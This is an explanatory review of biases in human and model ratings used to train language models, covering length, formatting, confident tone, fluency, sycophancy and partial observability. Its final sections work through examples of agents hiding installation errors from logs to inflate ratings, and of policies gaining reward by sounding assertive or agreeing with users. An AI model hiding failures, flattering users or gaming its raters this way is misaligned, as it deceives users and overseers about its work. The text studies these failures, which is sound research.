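Experiments with rewritten answers test the effect of length more directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o lengthen answers to one-sentence questions while changing nothing else. It then shortened the lengthened versions, so that both answers in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and ties and split votes left 89 usable pairs. The majority preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of these. With this many pairs, the figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, but it is still well below half.

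Some of the long answers contained detail that the short ones lacked. In one example, the short answer lists improved cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and reduced stress as benefits of exercise. The long one adds jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. People in this experiment still mostly preferred the short versions, whereas Kim and colleagues, citing work from 2023, write that human raters often prefer longer answers even when the content is the same.

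Lawyers responded differently. In the original part of *JudgmentBench*, the better document was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again, with a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the better one by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

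The researchers split the original result into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that does not, assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$0.5+Q+L=0.703 \qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437$$

Half the difference between the two win rates gives $L$ = 0.133, which leaves $Q$ = 0.07. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the better document's original advantage over a 50% win rate. But the AI model may have filled the extra space with useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a bias toward length from a real improvement. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 41 points for the drop in the win rate.

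Direct evidence from people is therefore limited. The two experiments are small, neither holds content completely fixed, and their results conflict. A better experiment would check that a short and a long version of the same answer make exactly the same claims, then randomly assign raters to see one of them. The existing evidence does not establish that people in general like length for its own sake.

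### How models exaggerate a lean

The evidence of length bias is stronger for reward models than for human raters. On the same rewritten pairs, the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, whereas people preferred it 33.7% of the time.

Even a reward model that fits its data accurately can turn a small preference into a large one. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, a policy that only maximizes the reward model's score will write long answers every time.

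A reward model may also rely on length instead of learning what makes an answer good. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six reward models trained on human choices. The models correctly predicted between 56% and 64% of the choices held back from training, while always picking the longer answer would have been right 59.78% of the time. When the researchers removed the question or swapped it for an unrelated one, the models kept the same preference in over 85% of cases. This could reflect qualities that are recognizable without the question, such as clear writing, but the models' scores also rose steadily with length.

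Reward models' biases are not all exaggerations of biases in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their four reward models and found about the same relationship between length and choice as in the rewritten pairs, where people tended to prefer shorter responses. The reward models still favored longer ones, so they must have picked up this preference in some other way, perhaps from features that correlate with length or from the language models they were built on.

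Developers also use language models directly as judges, asking them to choose between two answers as a person would. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested model judges on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties. Every model leaned toward the longer answer.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) found a smaller gap between models and people. The study collected human judgments on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and gave the same pairs to twelve language models. The models chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the people 60.2%. When judging overall quality, the models favored the longer answer no more than people did if the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the models chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

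Random mistakes by the annotators could produce this gap even if the models had no stronger preference for length, because such mistakes pull the annotators' recorded choices toward 50%. If the annotators would have chosen the longer answer 64.6% of the time without mistakes, but picked the wrong answer by accident in 15% of cases, the recorded figure would be 60.2%. A model that shared their preferences and made no random mistakes would then appear to have a stronger preference for length. Only one annotator labeled each pair, so the error rate cannot be estimated from the data. Random mistakes cannot explain the results for the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because they cannot turn a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones.

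### Lists, bold text and emoji

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, since a developer can remove bold text without changing a word. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared formatting in the winning and losing answers of two large datasets:

| | People's votes in Chatbot Arena | GPT-4's choices in AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Winners with lists | 38.8% | 61.7% |
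| Losers with lists | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| Winners with bold text | 7.6% | 42.8% |
| Losers with bold text | 4.5% | 16.8% |

Both kinds of judge chose formatted answers more often, but this could be because better models use more formatting. Zhang and colleagues therefore made 200 pairs of answers for each kind of formatting, identical except that one answer had its formatting removed. They had models judge these pairs, but not people. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emoji 86.75% and the version with a list 75.75%. Reward models varied much more, with one preferring lists 50.5% of the time and another 93.5%.

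In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people judged a similar set, in which GPT-4o had rewritten answers to be more structured. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. In this experiment, people favored the same content when it had more structure, but not when it was longer.

A preference for formatted answers is not always an error. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, so a rater who scores it higher for helpfulness may be right. But if raters are judging accuracy, turning the same claims into a list should not change their ratings.

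A small number of biased examples can give a reward model a strong preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with lists from a training dataset, then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When the added pairs equaled 0.7% of the original dataset's size, the trained reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same amount of data favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The effect is probably so large because the answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so no other feature predicts which one wins.

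### Padding and elaboration

If judges simply liked length, repeating an answer three times would improve its chances. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found the opposite with GPT-4 as the judge. They explain the effect of length by splitting the perceived quality of an answer into two parts:

$$\text{quality} = \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

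Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by how unpredictable its text is given the question. Repeating a sentence adds almost no information, because a reader can predict the copy from the original.

For example, an answer might have a desirability of 5 and an information mass of 3, for a total of 8. Pasting it three times leaves the information mass at 3 but makes the answer look broken, which might lower its desirability to 2 and the total to 5. Adding relevant detail to the original answer might raise the information mass to 5 and the total to 10. Both changes make the answer longer, but only the added detail makes it more likely to win.

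GPT-4's choices fit this account. It preferred an ordinary answer to one repeated three times or filled with broad, unrelated detail. It preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones. People also preferred detail. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, detailed answers won 61.61% of human judgments and concise answers won 10.81%. When the opposing answer was of similar length, these win rates were 56.02% and 29.56%, about half as far from 50%.

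The account is less useful for predicting how a judge will respond to a new kind of padding, because if a longer answer loses, one can always say that its desirability fell. The measure of information also ignores whether the information is true or useful. An invented statistic counts as information because it is hard to predict from the question.

Fluent filler can fool model judges because it looks like elaboration, which makes it harder to spot than a pasted copy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding any facts. Three model judges favored the padded version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. When the longer answer was actually more complete, the same judges chose it over a shortened version in 88% to 100% of pairs.

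Model judges may respond more to how informative an answer looks than to its length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measured the two separately in models that judge answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but did only slightly better than guessing when it was the wrong choice in half.

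### An effect that depends on the prompt

The evidence does not fit the simplest model of length bias, in which every word adds a fixed bonus. A fixed bonus cannot make people both reject wordy answers to one-sentence questions and prefer detailed answers to concise ones. In the original *JudgmentBench* comparisons, it would also have given the longer document a much bigger advantage when the gap in length was larger. But the better document, nearly always the longer one, won 64.0% of comparisons when the gap was at most 337 words and 65.7% when it was more than 961. The lawyers seem to have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was.

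The length effect also depends on the question. Chen and colleagues found that it grew by 1.38 rating points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics. If the effect is 5.56 points for a prompt of average length, it would be about 6.9 for a prompt one standard deviation longer and 4.2 for a prompt one standard deviation shorter. The effect varies between raters too, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

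A more realistic model therefore lets the effect of length depend on the prompt $x$ and the rater $j$:

$$\text{length effect} = b_{x,j}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{words in the longer answer}}{\text{words in the shorter answer}}\right)$$

The logarithm makes the effect depend on the ratio of the lengths, so going from 100 words to 200 has the same effect as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Chen and colleagues also used the logarithm of length, though the lawyers' choices suggest that the effect may level off even faster. If $b$ is 1 for a request to explain a contract and −1 for a yes-or-no question, doubling the length raises the explanation's rating by 0.69 points and lowers the yes-or-no answer's rating by the same amount.

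Some of this variation is not error, because a complicated question often needs a longer answer. Only the part of $b$ that remains when content is held constant is a bias, and nobody has measured how that part varies across prompts. A developer who subtracted the same amount per word from every rating would penalize a thorough explanation of a contract as heavily as an equally long, padded answer to a yes-or-no question.

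## Confidence, fluency and agreement with the rater

Raters can score an answer higher because it sounds confident, reads smoothly or agrees with them. The evidence that this leads to mistakes is strongest for confidence, because researchers have varied how confident answers to factual questions sound and compared people's judgments with the truth. The evidence is weaker for agreement. Those experiments are larger and more recent, but most concern advice and opinions, where it is harder to say which answer deserved the higher rating. The evidence is weakest for fluency, because the best of it comes from general psychology rather than ratings of AI outputs.

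### Factual errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They varied the style of the answers with instructions that raters could not see. For some answers, they told the model to sound cautious and unsure, as if the topic were unfamiliar. For others, they told it to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. They gave no style instruction for the rest.

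Crowdworkers rated 1,500 outputs. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked several kinds of error, and a third scored how assertive and how complex each output was. Nobody worked in more than one group. The second group was instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google when marking factual errors.

To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error. They call the results "expert" annotations, but the experts were the paper's own authors, who knew what the experiment was testing. They concede that their judgments are not strictly unbiased. The results for factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused, were as follows:

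| Hidden instruction | Outputs that crowdworkers marked wrong | Outputs that the authors marked wrong | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that raters approve. The last column follows from the other two if the authors were right and every error the crowdworkers marked was real. If some of those were false alarms, the crowdworkers missed even more. The rates are for a panel's majority verdict on each output, so individual crowdworkers may have noticed errors but been outvoted.

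Crowdworkers and authors ranked the three styles in opposite orders by error rate. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. But the authors' percentages correspond to just 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, which is too few to establish that assertive answers contain more errors. There is stronger evidence that crowdworkers miss a larger share of the errors in assertive answers. Even if all three styles had the same true error rate of about 20%, crowdworkers would have caught roughly 36% of the errors in cautious answers and 11% of those in assertive ones.

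Asking a model for an assertive answer made people miss more of its errors and slightly raised its quality scores, while cautious answers scored lowest. These effects are causal because the researchers chose the instructions. But the instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and their remaining errors may have been easier to spot. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the effect comes from tone alone.

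The paper's best-known figures are only correlations. Quality scores correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, or 46% and 28% of the variance. These percentages overlap because people also tended to rate simply worded answers as less assertive. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers could seem more assertive because they are good, rather than the reverse. Complex language did not have the same effect on error detection. The lowest possible miss rates were 80% for simple language and 76% for complex language.

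### Why this is worse than noise

Ignoring false alarms, the share of outputs that raters mark wrong is

$$\text{marked wrong}=\text{actually wrong}\times(1-\text{miss rate})$$

Suppose 20% of cautious answers and 25% of assertive answers are wrong. If raters miss 80% of errors in both styles, they mark 4% of the cautious answers and 5% of the assertive ones as wrong. This shrinks the gap, but the cautious answers still rate better. With the miss rates from the experiment, 43% for cautious answers and 91% for assertive ones, raters mark 11.4% of the cautious answers and 2.3% of the assertive ones as wrong. The assertive answers then appear to have about a fifth as many errors as the cautious ones, when they actually have more. Collecting more ratings would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

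Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. In the measurement equation it is an interaction, because tone changes how much a hidden flaw affects the rating. A reward model trained on such verdicts would learn to associate an assertive tone with accuracy. A policy could then raise its reward by sounding more assertive without becoming more accurate. If 20% of its answers are wrong, rewriting them in an assertive tone cuts the share that raters mark as wrong from 11.4% to 1.8%.

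### Stated certainty and trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied confidence more cleanly by keeping a model's answer to a factual question the same and changing the explanation. Each explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by long reasons, short reasons or none. In the versions without reasons, only the statement of certainty differed. The 179 participants, most of them without special knowledge of the subjects, estimated the probability that each answer was right.

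Each step up in stated certainty raised people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, for all three models that supplied answers. Longer explanations also raised these estimates, which may be one reason raters sometimes favor length. But the extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%.

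Trusting a confident answer is sometimes reasonable. If a model is right 90% of the time when it sounds sure and 50% of the time when it sounds unsure, a rater who cannot check the facts should favor the answers that sound sure. Steyvers and colleagues looked separately at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in those cases. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored only 59% to 60% on telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their wording did not convey.

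Ratings can make that problem worse. If raters favor certainty, they reward a confident tone whether the model's answer is right or wrong, and the tone becomes less informative.

More recent studies also find that people's trust in an answer can rise without their judgment improving. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a large preregistered experiment on how features of an answer affect reliance. According to a summary of it in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on incorrect ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites work in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

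Displaying a model's uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. People seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

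People probably still trust confident wording from current models, because the effect depends mainly on how people read, but the size of the effect is unknown. No one seems to have repeated the experiment by Hosking and colleagues on 2026 models, and the miss rates of 43% and 91% for 2023 models should not serve as estimates for today's.

### Fluency

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, which can depend on how it is presented, whether they have seen or heard it before and whether the speaker's accent is familiar. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) review this work in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* and argue that raters of AI outputs can make the same mistake. They connect it to the halo effect, in which a general impression influences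 judgments of particular qualities. A rater who finds an answer pleasant to read may score it higher for accuracy without checking its facts.

Hosking and colleagues found a similar halo effect in an earlier experiment on 900 outputs. As an attention check, they showed some answers with a prompt from a different answer. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The poor first impression seems to have affected their judgment of accuracy, though it came from irrelevance rather than clumsy writing.

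Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested writing quality more directly. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, then edited the answers by hand where needed. Some answers were correct, some contained planted factual errors, and others were factually correct but had an English learner's spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind had versions of about 100 and 50 words. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 "experts" with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. They compared every pair of answers and could declare a tie.

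The researchers report the results as Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores in the units of chess. A difference of $d$ points corresponds to a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

with a tie counting as half a win. Crowdworkers gave the correct long answers 1091 points and the long answers with several major factual errors 1025. The difference of 66 points means that a correct answer would win 59% of the time. The same calculation gives the other win rates for the correct long answer:

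| Opponent | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer with major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Long answer with grammar mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct short answer | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Yet crowdworkers penalized such errors no more than bad grammar, and less than brevity. Carelessness explains part of this, because random choices and ties pull every win rate toward 50%, but it can't explain why crowdworkers penalized brevity more than false claims.

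Wu and Aji report that judges prefer factual errors to grammatical ones, but their results show this clearly only for the two language models. The crowdworkers scored the two kinds of answer almost equally, and the experts strongly preferred the ungrammatical but correct answers. Experts made only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their figures are less precise. Neither group of people penalized bad grammar much, so the experiment is weak evidence that human raters reward fluent writing for its own sake and better evidence that crowdworkers seldom check facts.

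Asking about accuracy separately did not solve that problem. When Wu and Aji did so, crowdworkers rated the short answers with major errors at 955 and the correct short answers at 963, a win rate of 51% for the correct ones. Splitting the question only helps if raters check the answers. Elangovan and colleagues recommend breaking an answer into individual facts, so that a rater has to judge each one. They also found that 9 of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals had measured the factual correctness or completeness of AI answers by asking people for an overall impression on a scale.

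Fluency probably matters little when people compare two current models, since both write smoothly. Even among the 2023 models that Hosking and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of outputs had language errors. Fluency, like the rater's severity, still matters when someone scores a single answer or decides whether it is good enough to use.

### Agreement with the rater

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for its causes in 15,000 human choices between pairs of chatbot replies, from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 labeled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's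 beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

Any one feature had a modest effect, of up to about 6 percentage points. An advantage of that size turns an even split into 56 to 44, and a reward model would score the agreeable reply 0.24 higher. The result is a correlation and depends on GPT-4's labels. Replies that agree with the user may also differ in ways that the 23 features do not capture.

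Agreement differs from length or tone because the same text can please one rater and annoy another. Suppose half of all users support a policy and half oppose it, and each user rates an answer half a point too high if they agree with it and half a point too low if they disagree. If everyone rates the same answer, and it favors the policy, these errors cancel in the average. But if each user rates a reply in their own conversation, a model that agrees with every user gains half a point each time. Adding more users, or users with more varied opinions, does not reduce that error.

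One way around this is to have people other than the user rate the replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowdworkers then chose between a reply that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. To make the false replies as convincing as they could, the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Since the raters had no stake in the claims, their mistakes show how persuasive a false reply can be, rather than how much people like agreement.

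The best causal evidence on agreement itself comes from three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom online forum users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In all three, people rated the endorsing replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale. The endorsing replies also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

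One of these experiments varied warmth separately from agreement by giving the same kinds of reply in either a friendly, humanlike style or a neutral one. The style had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so a friendlier tone does not explain why people rated agreement higher. But every comparison was between approval and disapproval. The researchers left out replies that expressed neither, because people often read such replies as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for praise.

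*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a newer model. In the study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one kept the model's default behavior, one was mildly sycophantic and one was strongly sycophantic. People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the default.

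The default version may already have been so agreeable that more sycophancy could do little to raise its ratings. It agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers. The accuracy-first version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the default with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%. The strongly sycophantic version's tendency to give up correct answers did not noticeably lower its ratings, but its raters were discussing opinions and had no such errors to find. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed the versions' tone as well as how much they agreed, so the accuracy-first version may have been rated lower for how it disagreed.

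People can also find flattery excessive. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies to personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from critical to neutral or supportive replies, then fell for flattering ones. Together with the GPT-5.4-mini results, this suggests that disagreement lowers a reply's rating more than extra flattery raises it. Raters still prefer agreement in replies from current models, but their ratings don't rise steadily with the amount of agreement.

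Some of this preference is a matter of taste, not measurement error. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choices are good evidence of which chatbot they enjoyed, but a developer who used them to train a model to give better advice would be treating enjoyment as a measure of advice quality.

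## What the rater cannot see or work out

In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Raters watched videos of its attempts and sometimes approved one in which the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. They were right to favor grasping but misjudged whether it had happened.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this case to argue that people rate what they believe an AI did. A developer who knew that the raters thought the hand was holding the ball could treat their approval as approval of grasping, and so learn correctly from a mistaken rating.

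Raters can form false beliefs when they see only part of what happened, as with the robot hand, or when they see everything but can't work out what it means, as when someone without mathematical training reads a flawed proof.

### Rating by belief

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what an AI agent did, a situation known as partial observability. Given an observation $o$, the rater considers each course of events $s$ that could have produced it, assigns it a probability $B(s \mid o)$, and averages:

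$$\text{believed value}(o)=\sum_s B(s \mid o)\times\text{value}(s)$$

If a finished task is worth 10 and an unfinished one 0, a rater who is 70% sure that the agent finished gives the task a believed value of 7. The rater then chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using believed values in place of true ones.

Ordinary RLHF does not account for this difference. If the same events always look the same to the rater, a reward model with unlimited data learns the believed values, and training favors whatever looks best. Lang and colleagues show that believed and true values would agree on average if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Training on believed values would then do no harm, but they call that case unrealistic. Raters seldom know a policy so well, and the policy keeps changing during training.

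### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Suppose an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. The rater reads a log of the results, and the agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. The setup comes from Lang and colleagues, but the numbers here are simpler than theirs:

| What happened | True value | What the rater sees | Believed value |
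|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 10 | Success message | 10 |
| Installation failed, error visible | −2 | Error message | −2 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing about CUDA | −1 |
| Agent never tried | 0 | Nothing about CUDA | −1 |

When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. The believed value is therefore 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0, or −1. A hidden failure gets a better rating than a visible one, even though it is the worst outcome, because the user doesn't find out that the software is broken.

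If installation succeeds half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible averages 4 in both true value and ratings. An agent that hides them averages 2.5 in true value but 4.5 in ratings, so training on the ratings favors hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define a policy's overestimation error as the average amount by which believed value exceeds true value, counting any underestimate as zero. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its overestimation error and average rating are both higher. Here, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 2 and the average rating from 4 to 4.5. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

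A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If the rater thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than 40% of the time, an agent would get a lower rating for hiding a failure than for showing it. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated rater's choices in their version of the task, and the agents switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the point the theory predicted.

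A rater's suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the agent must install NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. The agent can also turn on a detailed log that proves the installation worked, but the user would rather not read it. A quiet success is worth 10, a success with the log is worth 8, and skipping the installation is worth 0. If the rater thinks silence means success only 60% of the time, a quiet success gets a rating of 6 and a success with the log gets 8. Training therefore favors turning on the log, although that outcome is worth less.

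This is overjustification, which means that a policy has both a lower underestimation error (the average amount by which true value exceeds believed value) and a lower true value than a reference policy. The long log reduces the underestimation error from 4 to 0 and the true value from 10 to 8. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

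More trust doesn't fix the NumPy example either. If the rater thinks silence means success 90% of the time, silence gets a rating of 9, which is higher than the long log's. But the agent can also produce silence by skipping the installation, and if installations sometimes fail with an error message, skipping gets the highest average rating. No level of trust leads the agent to install NumPy quietly, which is what the user wants.

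Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is best by the ratings, but not truly best, must show at least one of these two failures. The proof rests on a simple identity:

$$\text{rating}-\text{true value}=\text{overestimation}-\text{underestimation}$$

For any one policy, the average rating minus the average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. For the agent that hides CUDA errors, 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 − 0. The policy that the ratings favor has a higher rating and a lower true value than a truly best policy that they do not favor, so its rating minus its true value is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation is deceptive inflation here, because the rating is also higher, and less underestimation is overjustification, because the true value is also lower.

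The theorem concerns ideal policies and unlimited data, so whether training teaches real models to exploit these gaps is a separate question.

### Actual and believed features

Nobody assigns a probability to every course of events that could have produced a 1,000-line log. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether code is correct or easy to read. The true value of an output is the sum of its actual features, each multiplied by its worth to the rater. The rating is the same sum with believed features:

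$$\text{true value}=\sum_k a_k w_k \qquad\qquad \text{rating}=\sum_k b_k w_k$$

Here $a_k$ is how much of feature $k$ the output has, $b_k$ is how much the rater believes it has, and $w_k$ is what the feature is worth. If a successful grasp is worth 10, an attempt that only looks like one has $a=0$ and $b=1$, so its true value is 0 and its rating is 10.

This makes rating hard-to-check outputs a true errors-in-variables problem, meaning a regression with mismeasured inputs. The mismeasured input is the rater's, not the reward model's, because raters respond to the features they believe the output has, while the reward model can only relate their ratings to the actual output.

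For example, suppose half of all programs are correct, correctness is worth 10, and the rater can't check the code but sees a clue that is right 80% of the time. After a favorable clue, the rater correctly concludes that the program has an 80% chance of being correct and gives it an 8. After an unfavorable clue, the rater gives it a 2. Correct programs then average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2, or 6.8, and incorrect ones average 3.2. A developer who compares the two averages would conclude that correctness is worth 3.6 instead of 10.

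The standard formula for attenuation gives the same result. Believed correctness has a variance of 0.09 and actual correctness has a variance of 0.25, so the ratio is 0.36. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, and neither would better reasoning, because this rater already draws the right conclusion from each clue. But if the developer knew the rater's beliefs, they could easily calculate what correctness is worth. Ratings rise by 6 points when believed correctness rises by 0.6, so correctness is worth 10 points.

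The learning algorithm may also have information about only part of what happened. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) shows how errors in the algorithm's inferences carry over into the reward it learns.

### When the worth of correct code can be recovered

Lang and Forré ask what a developer could learn from ratings if the raters' beliefs were known. They assume that the developer knows the relevant features, how much of each feature every possible output has, and how much of each the rater believes is present in each rated example, but does not know how much each feature is worth.

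Suppose a rater cares about two features of a programming agent's work. A tidy test log is worth 1 point and correct code is worth 5. The rater can see the log but can't check the code, and gives these ratings:

| What the rater sees | Believed tidiness | Believed correctness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy log, all tests passed | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Messy log, all tests passed | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |

The second row gives 0.6 × (worth of correctness) = 3, so correctness is worth 5. From the first row, tidiness is then worth 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1. The developer has recovered what both qualities are worth, although the rater never knew whether either program was correct.

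Now suppose the rater judges correctness entirely by how tidy the log is. The believed correctness is 0.8 for a tidy log, 0.4 for a half-tidy one and 0 for a messy one, so the ratings are 5, 2.5 and 0. The messy log reveals nothing about the worths, because both beliefs and the rating are zero. The other two ratings give the same equation:

$$w_{\text{tidy}}+0.8\,w_{\text{correct}}=5$$

Many different pairs of worths satisfy it, and they disagree about which outputs are good:

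| Output | Tidy 1, correct 5 | Tidy 5, correct 0 | Tidy 9, correct −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy log, correct code | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Tidy log, broken code | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Messy log, correct code | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Messy log, broken code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of values is the true one, but every column fits the ratings exactly. By the values in the last column, the best possible output is broken code with a tidy log. More ratings of the same kind would not help the developer choose between the columns.

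Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of all the changes to the true values that would leave every rating the same. In the example, adding 4 to the worth of tidiness and subtracting 5 from the worth of correctness changes each rating by a multiple of 4 − 0.8 × 5, which is zero. A belief model, which describes the features and what the rater believes about them, is complete if there is no ambiguity.

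Completeness is guaranteed if the actual features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the believed features in the rated examples. In the first case, a messy log with correct code has features (0, 1), which is the believed (0, 0.6) divided by 0.6, so its true value is the rating of 3 divided by 0.6, or 5. In the second case, believed correctness is always 0.8 times believed tidiness, so no weighted sum of these beliefs gives (0, 1).

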